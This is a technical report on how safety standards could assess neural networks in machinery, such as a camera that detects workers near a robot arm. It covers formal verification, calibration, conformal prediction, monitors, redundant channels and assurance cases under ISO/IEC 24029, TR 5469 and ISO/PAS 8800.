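This success rate does not apply to industrial networks in general, because the people who proposed the tasks selected them in different ways. Some left out properties that a simple method could prove, and others left out most properties that had counterexamples. The total is also weak evidence about the largest networks, because only 18 tasks used VGGNet-16.

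Ladner and colleagues also report how six image classifiers, trained to be easy to verify, performed on 10,000 test photos each. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each photo. The table shows the results for the three narrower networks.

| Photos | Largest brightness change | Correct on the original photo | Proved correct for all changes | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
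| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the verifier had no proof for 17.5% of the photos even though the network classified the originals correctly. Timeouts explain at most 6.6 percentage points of this. For the rest, at least 10.9% of all the photos, a change of two brightness steps can make the network wrong. Training for a change of eight steps gave more protection against noise but lowered accuracy on the original photos from 83.5% to 57.2%. The robot's camera is allowed to miss only one approach in 11 million. The percentages above are for single photos and several classes, so they are not directly comparable with that limit, but the gap is very large.

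An assessor must also be able to trust the verifier. The organisers counted 955 answers from one new tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and its developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had none.

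If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the proof unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed when nobody finds the counterexample. To catch such errors, the competition includes artificial tasks with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that another program can check. This would also suit safety standards, since an assessor could rely on a small checking program.

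Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the camera's computer rounds after every operation. If a proof leaves a margin of only 0.00001 above the threshold, rounding errors could exceed it. The maker should therefore verify the rounded version of the network that runs in the camera and leave a margin for the remaining errors.

### Attacks and ordinary noise

A verifier looks for the worst possible change, which rarely happens by chance. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and all the weights have the same size *w*. An attacker who changes every pixel by *ε* in the most harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000*wε*. If each pixel instead goes up or down by *ε* at random, the typical shift is √10,000 × *wε*, or 100*wε*, which is a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes.

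A counterexample therefore does not mean that the camera will often fail in normal use. It matters more if someone might produce it deliberately. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner combine safety and security analysis for self-driving cars. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes another car's network detect an empty road. They rate the risk as high because the sticker could cause a crash, although the attacker needs to get close to the vehicle. Fewer people could place such a sticker in a closed factory hall, so the same weakness may pose less risk there.

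A standard could require the maker to report resistance to attacks for the security analysis and, separately, the miss rate under realistic disturbances for the failure budget. A proof that a network withstands the worst input change of a given size also covers random noise of that size, but requiring such a proof everywhere could exclude networks that rarely miss anyone in practice.

### Fog, dust and posture

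Fog on a road and dust in a hall change images by much more than two brightness steps. A simple formula for haze mixes each pixel with a uniform grey value *A*:

*x*′ = (1 − *a*)*x* + *aA*

Suppose a worker's overalls have brightness 40, the floor has 120 and the haze has 200. If half the light reaching the camera comes from the haze, *a* is 0.5. The overalls then appear at 120 and the floor at 160. The overalls have changed by 80 steps, which is 40 times the radius of a proof that covers changes of up to two steps.

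Increasing the radius to 80 does not help, because the permitted changes would then include raising every pixel of the overalls from 40 to 120, the brightness of the bare floor. If the rest of the worker could also be changed to match the floor, the network would pass verification only if it stopped the arm for an image of an empty floor, which no useful network would do. An unusual posture causes the same difficulty because pixels change from floor to overalls and back as the body moves.

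Engineers can instead describe the disturbance by its own parameter. With the haze formula, the verifier would examine a single variable, *a*, over every value from 0 to 0.5. The proof would cover strong haze without covering an empty floor. However, real dust is uneven, scatters lamplight and settles on the lens, so its effect on the image may not follow the formula.

The competition includes several tasks of this kind. In one, the object classifier's output must stay the same when the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A camera bracket on a factory ceiling probably moves more than that when a forklift passes. Another task joins a network that slants handwritten digits to one that recognises them. The proof covers every slanted digit the first network can produce within a given range.

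A maker could try the same with a network that generates crouching workers. The proof would cover only the workers the network generates, so the maker would have to show that they include all the relevant postures. This is much the same difficulty as showing that simulated workers behave like real ones.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

ISO/IEC (2021) published Part 1 of the series as a technical report that gives an overview of methods. Part 2 is a full international standard with requirements. It covers four kinds of property:

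- Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies when the input changes.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most.
- Reachability concerns whether a system controlled by the network can get into certain states, such as a collision.

For stability, ISO/IEC requires developers to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect. For sensitivity, they must also state the thresholds they will check. The camera's maker could claim that the "stop" signal persists under every change of up to two brightness steps to any of 500 listed images, and an assessor could check this claim with a verifier. However, the rules let the developer choose the radius (here, two brightness steps) and the number of images.

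ISO/IEC (2025) drafted Part 3 on statistical methods, which allow tests of larger and more varied changes. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. The draft requires developers to identify possible disturbances, test them separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. For the camera, this would mean tests with dust, dim light, and both together.

One of its methods compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions. If the network misses 1% of people in clear air and 3% in dust, the drop is two percentage points. The network counts as robust in this respect if the drop is below a threshold, which the developer must choose beforehand and justify from the task, the conditions of use, existing knowledge and good practice.

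A small drop in performance is not enough for safety, because a network that misses 10% of people in both clear air and dust shows no drop. The draft treats ordinary performance as a separate property, so a maker would have to meet limits on both ordinary performance and the drop.

The failure budget can be used to calculate a limit for a particular machine. If one approach in a thousand happens in dust, and the network's whole allowance is assigned to misses in dust, the network may miss at most 9 × 10⁻⁵ of those approaches, or about one in 11,000. Showing this takes about 33,000 approaches in dust without a miss. On a similar machine that runs around the clock with one approach a day, rather than ten an hour, the limit would be 240 times as high, or about 2%. No single limit on the drop therefore suits both machines, even though both require PL d.

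A standard could therefore require the calculation and leave the number to the machine builder. This works only for disturbances that the builder has identified and whose frequency somebody has measured. The draft also describes two methods that estimate robustness from the geometry of the network's decisions, but recommends using them only to compare networks.

### When a confidence score is a probability

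The network's score also looks like a probability. A score of 0.9 suggests that nine out of ten such images show a person. If this is true for every score, the network is calibrated:

P(person | score = *s*) = *s*

Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 images by score:

| Score | Images | Images with a person | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |
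| 0.1 | 700 | 105 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of images. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.055. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, the last row matters most for safety. According to the scores, it should contain 70 images with people, but it contains 105, and the network misses the people in all of them.

A low calibration error does not guarantee good detection. If people appear in 1% of images, a network that gives every image a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but never stops the arm. A low error can also hide rare misses. If 100,000 images each score 0.001, about 100 of them should show a person. If 200 do, there are twice as many misses as expected, but the calibration error is only 0.001.

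Developers can often improve calibration after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. A raw output of 4 becomes a probability of 0.98, or 0.88 if it is first divided by 2. This can correct exaggerated confidence, but it does not change whether the raw output is above zero, so with a threshold of 0.5 the camera stops the arm for the same images as before. The correction may become inaccurate if the light or the workers' clothing changes.

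The draft of Part 3 includes other measures of uncertainty, such as entropy. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the network gives both answers a score of 0.5, and falls to 0.08 bits for a score of 0.01. ISO/IEC suggests that low entropy across all predictions indicates greater robustness. This can be misleading for safety, because a network that confidently misses the worker leaning into a crate also has low entropy.

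Monte Carlo dropout processes the same image several times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and measures how much the results vary. The draft warns about the amount of computation this requires. The robot has 50 milliseconds to process each camera image, so 20 repetitions would have to take 2.5 milliseconds each unless they ran in parallel.

A standard can specify how to calculate the calibration error, including how to group the scores and which images to use. But it has no basis for accepting an error of 0.05 for PL d and rejecting 0.06, because the dangerous failure rate depends on how many people receive scores below the threshold.

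### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, even if the scores are not calibrated. For the camera, it can be used to set the stopping threshold.

Suppose the maker records 999 approaches not used in training and notes the network's highest score during each one. The maker then sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of these scores. A new approach's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This holds for any network, but a poor one needs a very low threshold and stops the arm constantly.

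The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the recorded approaches and the new one would be just as likely in any other order. Independent approaches from an unchanging factory satisfy this assumption. It fails if the crates later arrive on low pallets and workers crouch more often, or if the maker treats successive video images as separate recordings.

The guarantee is also an average over all approaches. If 1% of approaches involve crouching, the camera could miss every crouching worker and still meet a 1% limit on misses. The maker can set a separate threshold for each posture, but that requires enough recordings of each, and the camera would have to recognise the posture before applying the matching threshold.

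Very low miss rates again require a lot of data. With *n* recordings, the strictest useful threshold is the lowest score among them, which limits the probability of a miss to 1/(*n* + 1). Meeting the network's allowance of 9 × 10⁻⁸ therefore takes about 11 million recorded approaches. The testing method needed 33 million because it gives 95% confidence for the particular network tested, whereas the conformal guarantee holds on average over the sets of recordings the maker might have collected.

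According to Ladner and colleagues, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University now also use conformal methods, and the developers of one say that these methods scale better to large networks but give only probabilistic guarantees. A standard can require the maker to state the probability, the number of recordings and the evidence for exchangeability. The acceptable probability still has to come from the machine's failure budget.

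### Detecting unfamiliar images

If conditions change, the camera could at least detect that an image is unlike its training data. Detectors score how unfamiliar an image is, for example by measuring its distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. The machine's response to an alarm depends on its safety architecture.

The draft of Part 3 distinguishes unusual inputs inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Rare German words are inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. The worker leaning into a crate is also an unusual input inside the domain, because the camera is supposed to handle this case. A detector that accepts everything inside the domain would correctly raise no alarm, but the network could still miss the worker.

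Testers often summarise a detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Testers also often fix one of the two error rates, missed unfamiliar images or false alarms, at 5% and report the other.

An error rate of 5% is far too high for the robot, whether the detector is flagging familiar images or missing unfamiliar ones. At 20 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images raises one false alarm every second on average. An eight-hour shift has 576,000 images, so limiting false alarms to one per shift requires a rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The detector could wait for several flagged images in a row, but this helps only if its errors on successive images are not strongly correlated.

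Unfamiliar images that the detector overlooks can also push the miss rate above the allowance. If one approach in 10,000 produces unfamiliar images, the detector overlooks 5% of these, and the network misses the person in half of the overlooked cases, there are 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per approach, about 28 times the allowance.

The test result also depends on which unfamiliar images the tester chooses. In photographs, a factory floor is easier to tell apart from a beach than from another factory. A detector that flags every beach as unfamiliar may still fail to flag a worker in a new type of reflective suit. A standard can therefore specify the error rates and require a list of the unfamiliar conditions in the test. The result is still not a general detection rate, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything the developers failed to foresee.

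### Saliency maps and how to check them

An explanation might reveal that a network relies on the wrong features before this causes a miss. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the difficulty of explaining learned behaviour as one reason AI in safety functions needs special consideration. ISO/IEC recommends a relevance property for tasks that a person could also do, so that people can check whether a network is right for the right reasons. For example, the most relevant pixels for a network that recognises vehicles might be those showing the wheels.

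A saliency map colours each pixel according to its influence on the result. The simplest kind shows how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, |∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ|. Near the image with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the two-pixel network's score is *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1, so both pixels have an influence of 1. Near the image with *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the score is 1.1 − 2*x*₂, so the first pixel has no influence and the second has an influence of 2. The explanation therefore changes between the two images, although both lie within the radius of 0.1 for which the verifier proved that the arm stops.

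ISO/IEC also warns in the draft of Part 3 that explanations can vary widely between inputs, and that generalising from them amplifies the bias of whoever interprets them. An assessor who has seen 50 convincing maps can therefore infer little from them about the next image.

Some saliency maps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared maps before and after replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, and they also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both cases. Simple gradient maps passed, but two popular variants, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps mostly trace edges in the image, so an inspector who sees the outline of a worker may conclude that the network recognised a person.

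Passing these checks shows only that a map responds to the network's parameters and training. It is harder to test whether the map is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for a decision. Testers commonly remove the pixels that the map highlights and see whether the score changes, but they have to replace those pixels with something. In the two-pixel network, the image with *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.4 scores 0.3. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score to 0.1, while replacing it with white leaves the score at 0.3, so whether the pixel seems to matter depends on the replacement.

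Researchers can also test the method by training a network to rely on a feature they chose. They might put a green dot on every training image that shows a person, confirm that the network relies on the dot, and check whether the map highlights it. This is a good test for green dots, but it doesn't show that the method works for other features. In an ordinary network, nobody knows beforehand which features the network relies on, so there is nothing to compare the map with.

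### Explanations as evidence

Explanations are still useful during development. If the maps for many images highlight the workers' heads, the camera's developers could suspect that the network depends on seeing heads. They could then record workers with hidden heads and count how many the network misses. This test provides the evidence for the safety argument, and its results remain valid even if the maps were wrong. A map could also have revealed that the bear classifier relied on the snow behind the bears.

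Pavlitska and colleagues similarly do not consider a lack of explainability directly hazardous, but say that it makes faults harder to trace and safety harder to validate. This supports requiring a record of the images and scores around each miss so that engineers can investigate, but it does not show that a camera with an explanation for every decision misses fewer people.

For relevance, Part 2 acknowledges that experts may disagree and that two networks can produce very different results that are both acceptable. It recommends agreeing on a way to settle such disputes, such as voting. An assessor can record the result of a vote, but the experts may all find the same misleading map convincing.

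Much of the interpretability research of 2026 is about which concepts the neurons in language models represent. Engineers could try the same methods on the camera's image network, but findings about a language model are not evidence about a person detector with different inputs and training. Even if the developers found a neuron in the camera's network that responds only to heads, they would still have to measure how often the network misses people whose heads are hidden.

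A standard can require developers to name the explanation method and its settings, show that the method's maps change when they randomise the network's parameters, and list the tests they added because of what they found. It could also define a measure, such as the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the person. But a minimum of 80%, for example, could not be justified. A method that traces outlines could exceed it with an untrained network, and nobody has established that networks that meet it miss fewer people than those that don't.

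## Conventional safeguards around a learned component

The builder of the robot cell can design the machine so that a conventional part keeps people safe whatever the network outputs. Nobody then needs a proven miss rate for the network, which robustness proofs, confidence scores and explanations do not provide. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a system that tolerates a failure is preferable to one in which engineers have only improved the AI, and machine learning does not change the principles for designing such systems.

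Existing standards cover this approach best because they never required a machine's ordinary controls to be reliable. A press may have a cheap controller as long as the light curtain and its switch reach the required performance level. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that plans a robot arm's movements. The safeguard has a written specification, components with known lifetimes and code that a reviewer can read, so the usual rules apply to it in full.

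TR 5469 describes three designs, which builders can combine. One backup it mentions is switching off the power, so the last row of the table lists the resulting safe state separately. TR 5469 does not assign usage levels to the designs, but the levels follow from its definitions.

| Design | In the robot cell | Usage level of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with fixed limits | A learned planner moves the arm, and ordinary code limits its position and speed | C |
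| Switching to a simpler channel | A learned planner moves the arm until an ordinary monitor switches to a simple controller | C, but A1 for a learned monitor that switches automatically |
| Redundant and diverse channels | Two networks look for people, and either can stop the arm | A1 |
| Safe state | The drive loses power after a stop signal | A1 if a network gives the signal, C if a network only affects how often a conventional sensor gives it |

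### Fixed limits on the output

Suppose a learned planner plans the movements of a robot arm, and the gripper must never pass a line 2 metres from the base, where a walkway begins. A supervisor, a short program on the safety controller, uses sensors in the joints to measure the gripper's position *x* and its speed *v* towards the line.

Checking the position alone is not enough, because the arm needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop when it brakes at *a*. At 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 centimetres. The supervisor therefore calculates

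*h* = 2 − *x* − *v*²/(2*a*)

While *h* is positive, the planner may command any movement. When *h* reaches zero, the supervisor applies the brakes. From then on, *x* grows as fast as the braking distance shrinks, so *h* stays at zero and the gripper stops at the line. Control engineers call a function like *h* a barrier function. A real supervisor also needs a margin for its reaction time. If it takes 20 milliseconds to react and the gripper is moving at 2 metres per second, the margin is 4 centimetres.

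The proof does not use the planner's parameters. It assumes that the sensors read correctly and that the brakes achieve the stated rate with the heaviest crate. An engineer can test both assumptions.

The limiter reduces performance somewhat. If a shelf stands 10 centimetres before the line, the arm must be moving at no more than 1 metre per second when it reaches the shelf, even if the walkway is empty. TR 5469 warns that limits can become so tight that the system merely behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

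The safeguard is independent of the network only if the builder assumes that the planner could break the limit at any moment. To save money on the supervisor, a builder might instead count on the planner rarely doing so. If the planner breaks the limit once in 1,000 hours and the supervisor fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one dangerous event in a million hours. This calculation relies on a failure rate for the planner that nobody has shown, and it assumes that the supervisor does not fail in the same situations as the planner.

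### Switching to a simpler channel

In the second design, a monitor that detects a problem switches to a backup that engineers developed without AI. The monitor can check the network's inputs for unfamiliar images, its outputs for forbidden values, or its internal signals for unusual patterns. The backup might be a slow, fixed program for the arm, or it might cut the power.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three responses to a failure. A fail-safe system enters a state of minimal risk, such as a standstill. A fail-operational system continues with a redundant component, and a fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example at lower speed.

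The switch must happen while the backup can still prevent harm. If the planner has already driven the arm too fast to stop before the line, switching controllers does not help. Under TR 5469, the monitor should therefore check that a safe state is still reachable, as the supervisor does with *h*.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, combined several such measures for the electronics company Hitachi. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a worker enters the area in various ways. A planner learned the arm's movements by trial and error. The engineers identified which risks from a list of generic AI risks affected this arm, then chose measures to reduce them during operation. Together, these measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" that protects, monitors and checks the planner. The project ran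 from August 2024 to March 2025, according to the institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026).

In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but publishes no percentages, so another builder cannot compare it with the safety gain. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the result would only support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the chance of an unsafe one, and only for simulated workers. The case shows that engineers can build the designs in TR 5469 and that the measures complement each other, but it does not provide a failure rate for a real cell.

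### When a wrong output looks normal

A monitor can check a speed because a sensor measures it and the limit is a number. It cannot check the output "nobody in the zone" this way. That output is correct thousands of times a day, but the network gives the same output when it misses a worker. No rule about permitted outputs can separate the two cases, so the monitor needs other information about the same area.

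A monitor can use earlier images to check a learned component. Yang and Wang monitored a pedestrian detector in simulated driving with the rule that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

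With only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21%. The rule also works only if the detector has already found the pedestrian. When low sun blinded the camera for 1.5 seconds, the monitor detected that a pedestrian had vanished from the output, but it would have no earlier detection to compare against for someone who stepped out during the glare.

In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is a good rule for testing, where somebody has recorded which objects are people. It cannot work in a running car, because the monitor would have to identify the object as a person, which is the detector's task.

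A second network can also act as the monitor. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose image network and reject images where the two disagree. At a false positive rate of 5%, this raised the share of people the detector found in accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, which means it still missed about one person in six.

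The alternative is another sensor, such as a laser scanner, but the arm would then stop for crates again. If the network were allowed to cancel the scanner's signal when it recognises a crate, it could mistake a crouching worker for a crate, and the arm would keep moving. The network would therefore be back at level A1 and need a proven failure rate. ISO 13849 forbids ordinary signals from overruling safety signals because of situations like this.

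As a compromise, the scanner could reduce the arm's speed and force to a level at which contact does not injure anyone. The arm would then slow down for crates but keep working. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often crates enter the zone and how heavy they are, not on the quality of the network.

An annex to TR 5469 describes another approach, using the example of a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. A network estimates the distance to the surface shown at each point of a camera image, and ordinary code checks whether anything is inside the protected space. The annex puts the network at level A1 but in Class II. That classification is easier to defend for estimating distances than for detecting people, since a tester can measure a distance and use existing test pieces. However, because the code checks for any object, the platform stops for crates as well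 as people.

### How many misses two channels share

The builder could instead install two person detectors and stop the arm if either one reports a person. If each detector misses one approach in a thousand and the misses are independent, both miss the same approach with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as dark clothing against a dark floor. With *p* for the miss probability and *β* for the shared fraction, the probability that both miss is

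*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the result for independent misses. The shared misses account for almost all of it, so a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. Engineers already make this kind of calculation for hardware. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 10% as a conservative value of *β* for redundant hardware, but nobody has established a similar value for networks.

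Neither result is good enough for the robot, whose network may miss at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ of all approaches. Two fully independent detectors would meet that limit if each missed no more than 3 approaches in 10,000. If each missed one in 10,000, they could share at most one miss in 1,250.

Detectors can miss the same cases even if their developers never meet, because some cases are hard for every detector. Suppose 1% of approaches are hard, and each of two detectors independently misses a tenth of these and no others. Each detector then misses one approach in a thousand. Multiplying those two rates would suggest that both miss the same approach one time in a million, but the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) attributes the general argument for software to much earlier work by Eckhardt and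 Lee. Programmers working from the same specification tend to misread its unclear parts in the same way.

#### The experiment by Knight and Leveson

In the 1980s, some engineers expected separately written programs to fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them highly reliable. Knight and Leveson tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random cases.

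Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same subtle mistakes, such as assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, when rounding can make the results differ.

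Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program. It meant that voting can be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

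Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. Independent failures would have brought the average below one, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of several hundred.

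#### Shared errors between networks

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often image networks make the same mistakes. Using 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator, they compared two kinds of redundancy: different networks given the same image, and copies of one network given images from cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The table shows the average share of objects that every channel got wrong, counting missed objects and false detections.

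| Channels | Different networks, one camera | One network, several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

No voting rule can correct an error that all the channels make, so these figures are the best any combination could achieve. With two different networks, at least one was wrong on 27.5% of objects and both were wrong on 9.6%, so their individual error rates add up to 37.1%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 3.4% of objects, about a third of the measured share.

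The choice of networks also affects how often both are wrong on the same object. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, while the best pair with different structures were both wrong on 7.1%. This supports the advice in TR 5469 to use different training data, labelling rules, teams, sensors and types of AI. Some other forms of redundancy it lists deal only with hardware faults. For example, running a frozen network three times on the same image reveals a flipped bit, but every run makes the same learned mistakes.

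Sensors of different types should miss fewer of the same objects than two networks that share one camera, because darkness affects a camera but not a laser scanner. Different sensors can still fail together, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software and calibration faults among the causes. Software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults can shift measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. If a forklift bends the bracket that holds both the camera and the scanner, both may monitor the wrong strip of floor.

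Comparing two sensors' records does not reveal all the objects that both missed. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts objects by whether the camera, the laser sensor, both or neither detected them. The last group is the dangerous one, and the researchers can count it only because people annotated the recordings. When both sensors in a factory miss a worker, their records show no disagreement to investigate.

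ISO 13849 awards points for precautions against common-cause failures in hardware. A committee could write a similar list for networks, with points for separate training data or a different sensor, but nobody knows how many points correspond to a shared fraction of one in 1,250. To measure the fraction, a tester would have to observe about 3,750 misses by one detector, none of them shared. At one miss in 10,000 approaches, this takes 37.5 million approaches, more than the 33 million needed to test the pair directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reached a similar conclusion for ordinary software, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability.

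TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can find shared failures but cannot rule them out in situations that nobody simulated. A standard could reasonably require the maker to test the redundant channels together and report how often they fail together. It could also forbid multiplying the channels' miss rates without that evidence.

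### Machines without a simple safe stop

All these designs need a state in which the machine can do no harm. For the robot arm, that state is standing still with the drive switched off. The arm reaches it when the power fails and stays there without any computation.

A walking robot falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined this problem with a two-legged Unitree G1 that moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A certified light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified safety controller sent the stop command by radio. The robot had to stop when it received the command and stay balanced on its feet.

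In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, two switches cut the power, with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. The walking robot relies instead on its balance-control software to stop it, and that software runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established the software's rate of dangerous failures. Certified parts therefore cover everything from the light curtain to the controller's stop command, but not the stop itself.

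Stopping is also slow. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, but the robot needs 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest. If the robot has one foot in the air, it must finish the step first, because an abrupt halt can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. The standard for positioning safeguards assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, which means they would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time. The light curtain has to be even further away because the robot may also be walking towards the person.

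To test the response to lost communication, Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable stance in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the chance of a fall could still be as high as 22%, so they do not claim a performance level for the whole system.

If a network controls the robot's balance, the network is part of the safety function and therefore at level A1, even if every sensor and the stop command are conventional. A standard can require the builder to keep people out of the area into which the robot could fall, and to size that area using the slowest measured stop. A standard cannot yet assign a performance level to the stop, because that would need either a proven failure rate for the balancing software or a mechanical way to bring the robot safely to rest without that software.

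## Development processes and safety arguments

If a standards committee cannot set a maximum error for every learned component, it can still prescribe how developers work and what they must argue, and let them set the numerical limits. The car industry has taken this approach in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers must instead construct an assurance argument for each project.

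### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised type of diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the elements of GSN, most of which appear below in a case for the robot's camera.

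| Element | Meaning | In the case for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The camera and its computer have fewer than 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour |
| Context | Conditions under which the claim holds | One hall, 100 to 1,500 lux, ten approaches an hour |
| Strategy | A way of dividing the goal | Allow 10⁻⁷ an hour for hardware failures and the rest for missed workers |
| Sub-goal | A smaller claim | The network misses fewer than 8 × 10⁻⁸ of all approaches |
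| Solution | Evidence | No misses in 30,000 recorded approaches |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Future approaches resemble the recorded ones |

### How three car standards divide the work

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts for AI both ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) places a trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional code that prepares its input under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also applies if the function depends on complex sensors such as cameras. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance therefore needs ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, so its users start from safety requirements that other engineers have derived.

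*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a hazard can fall under one standard and not the other. Its example, from the chip maker Qualcomm, is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may let them do so where the car cannot steer itself safely.

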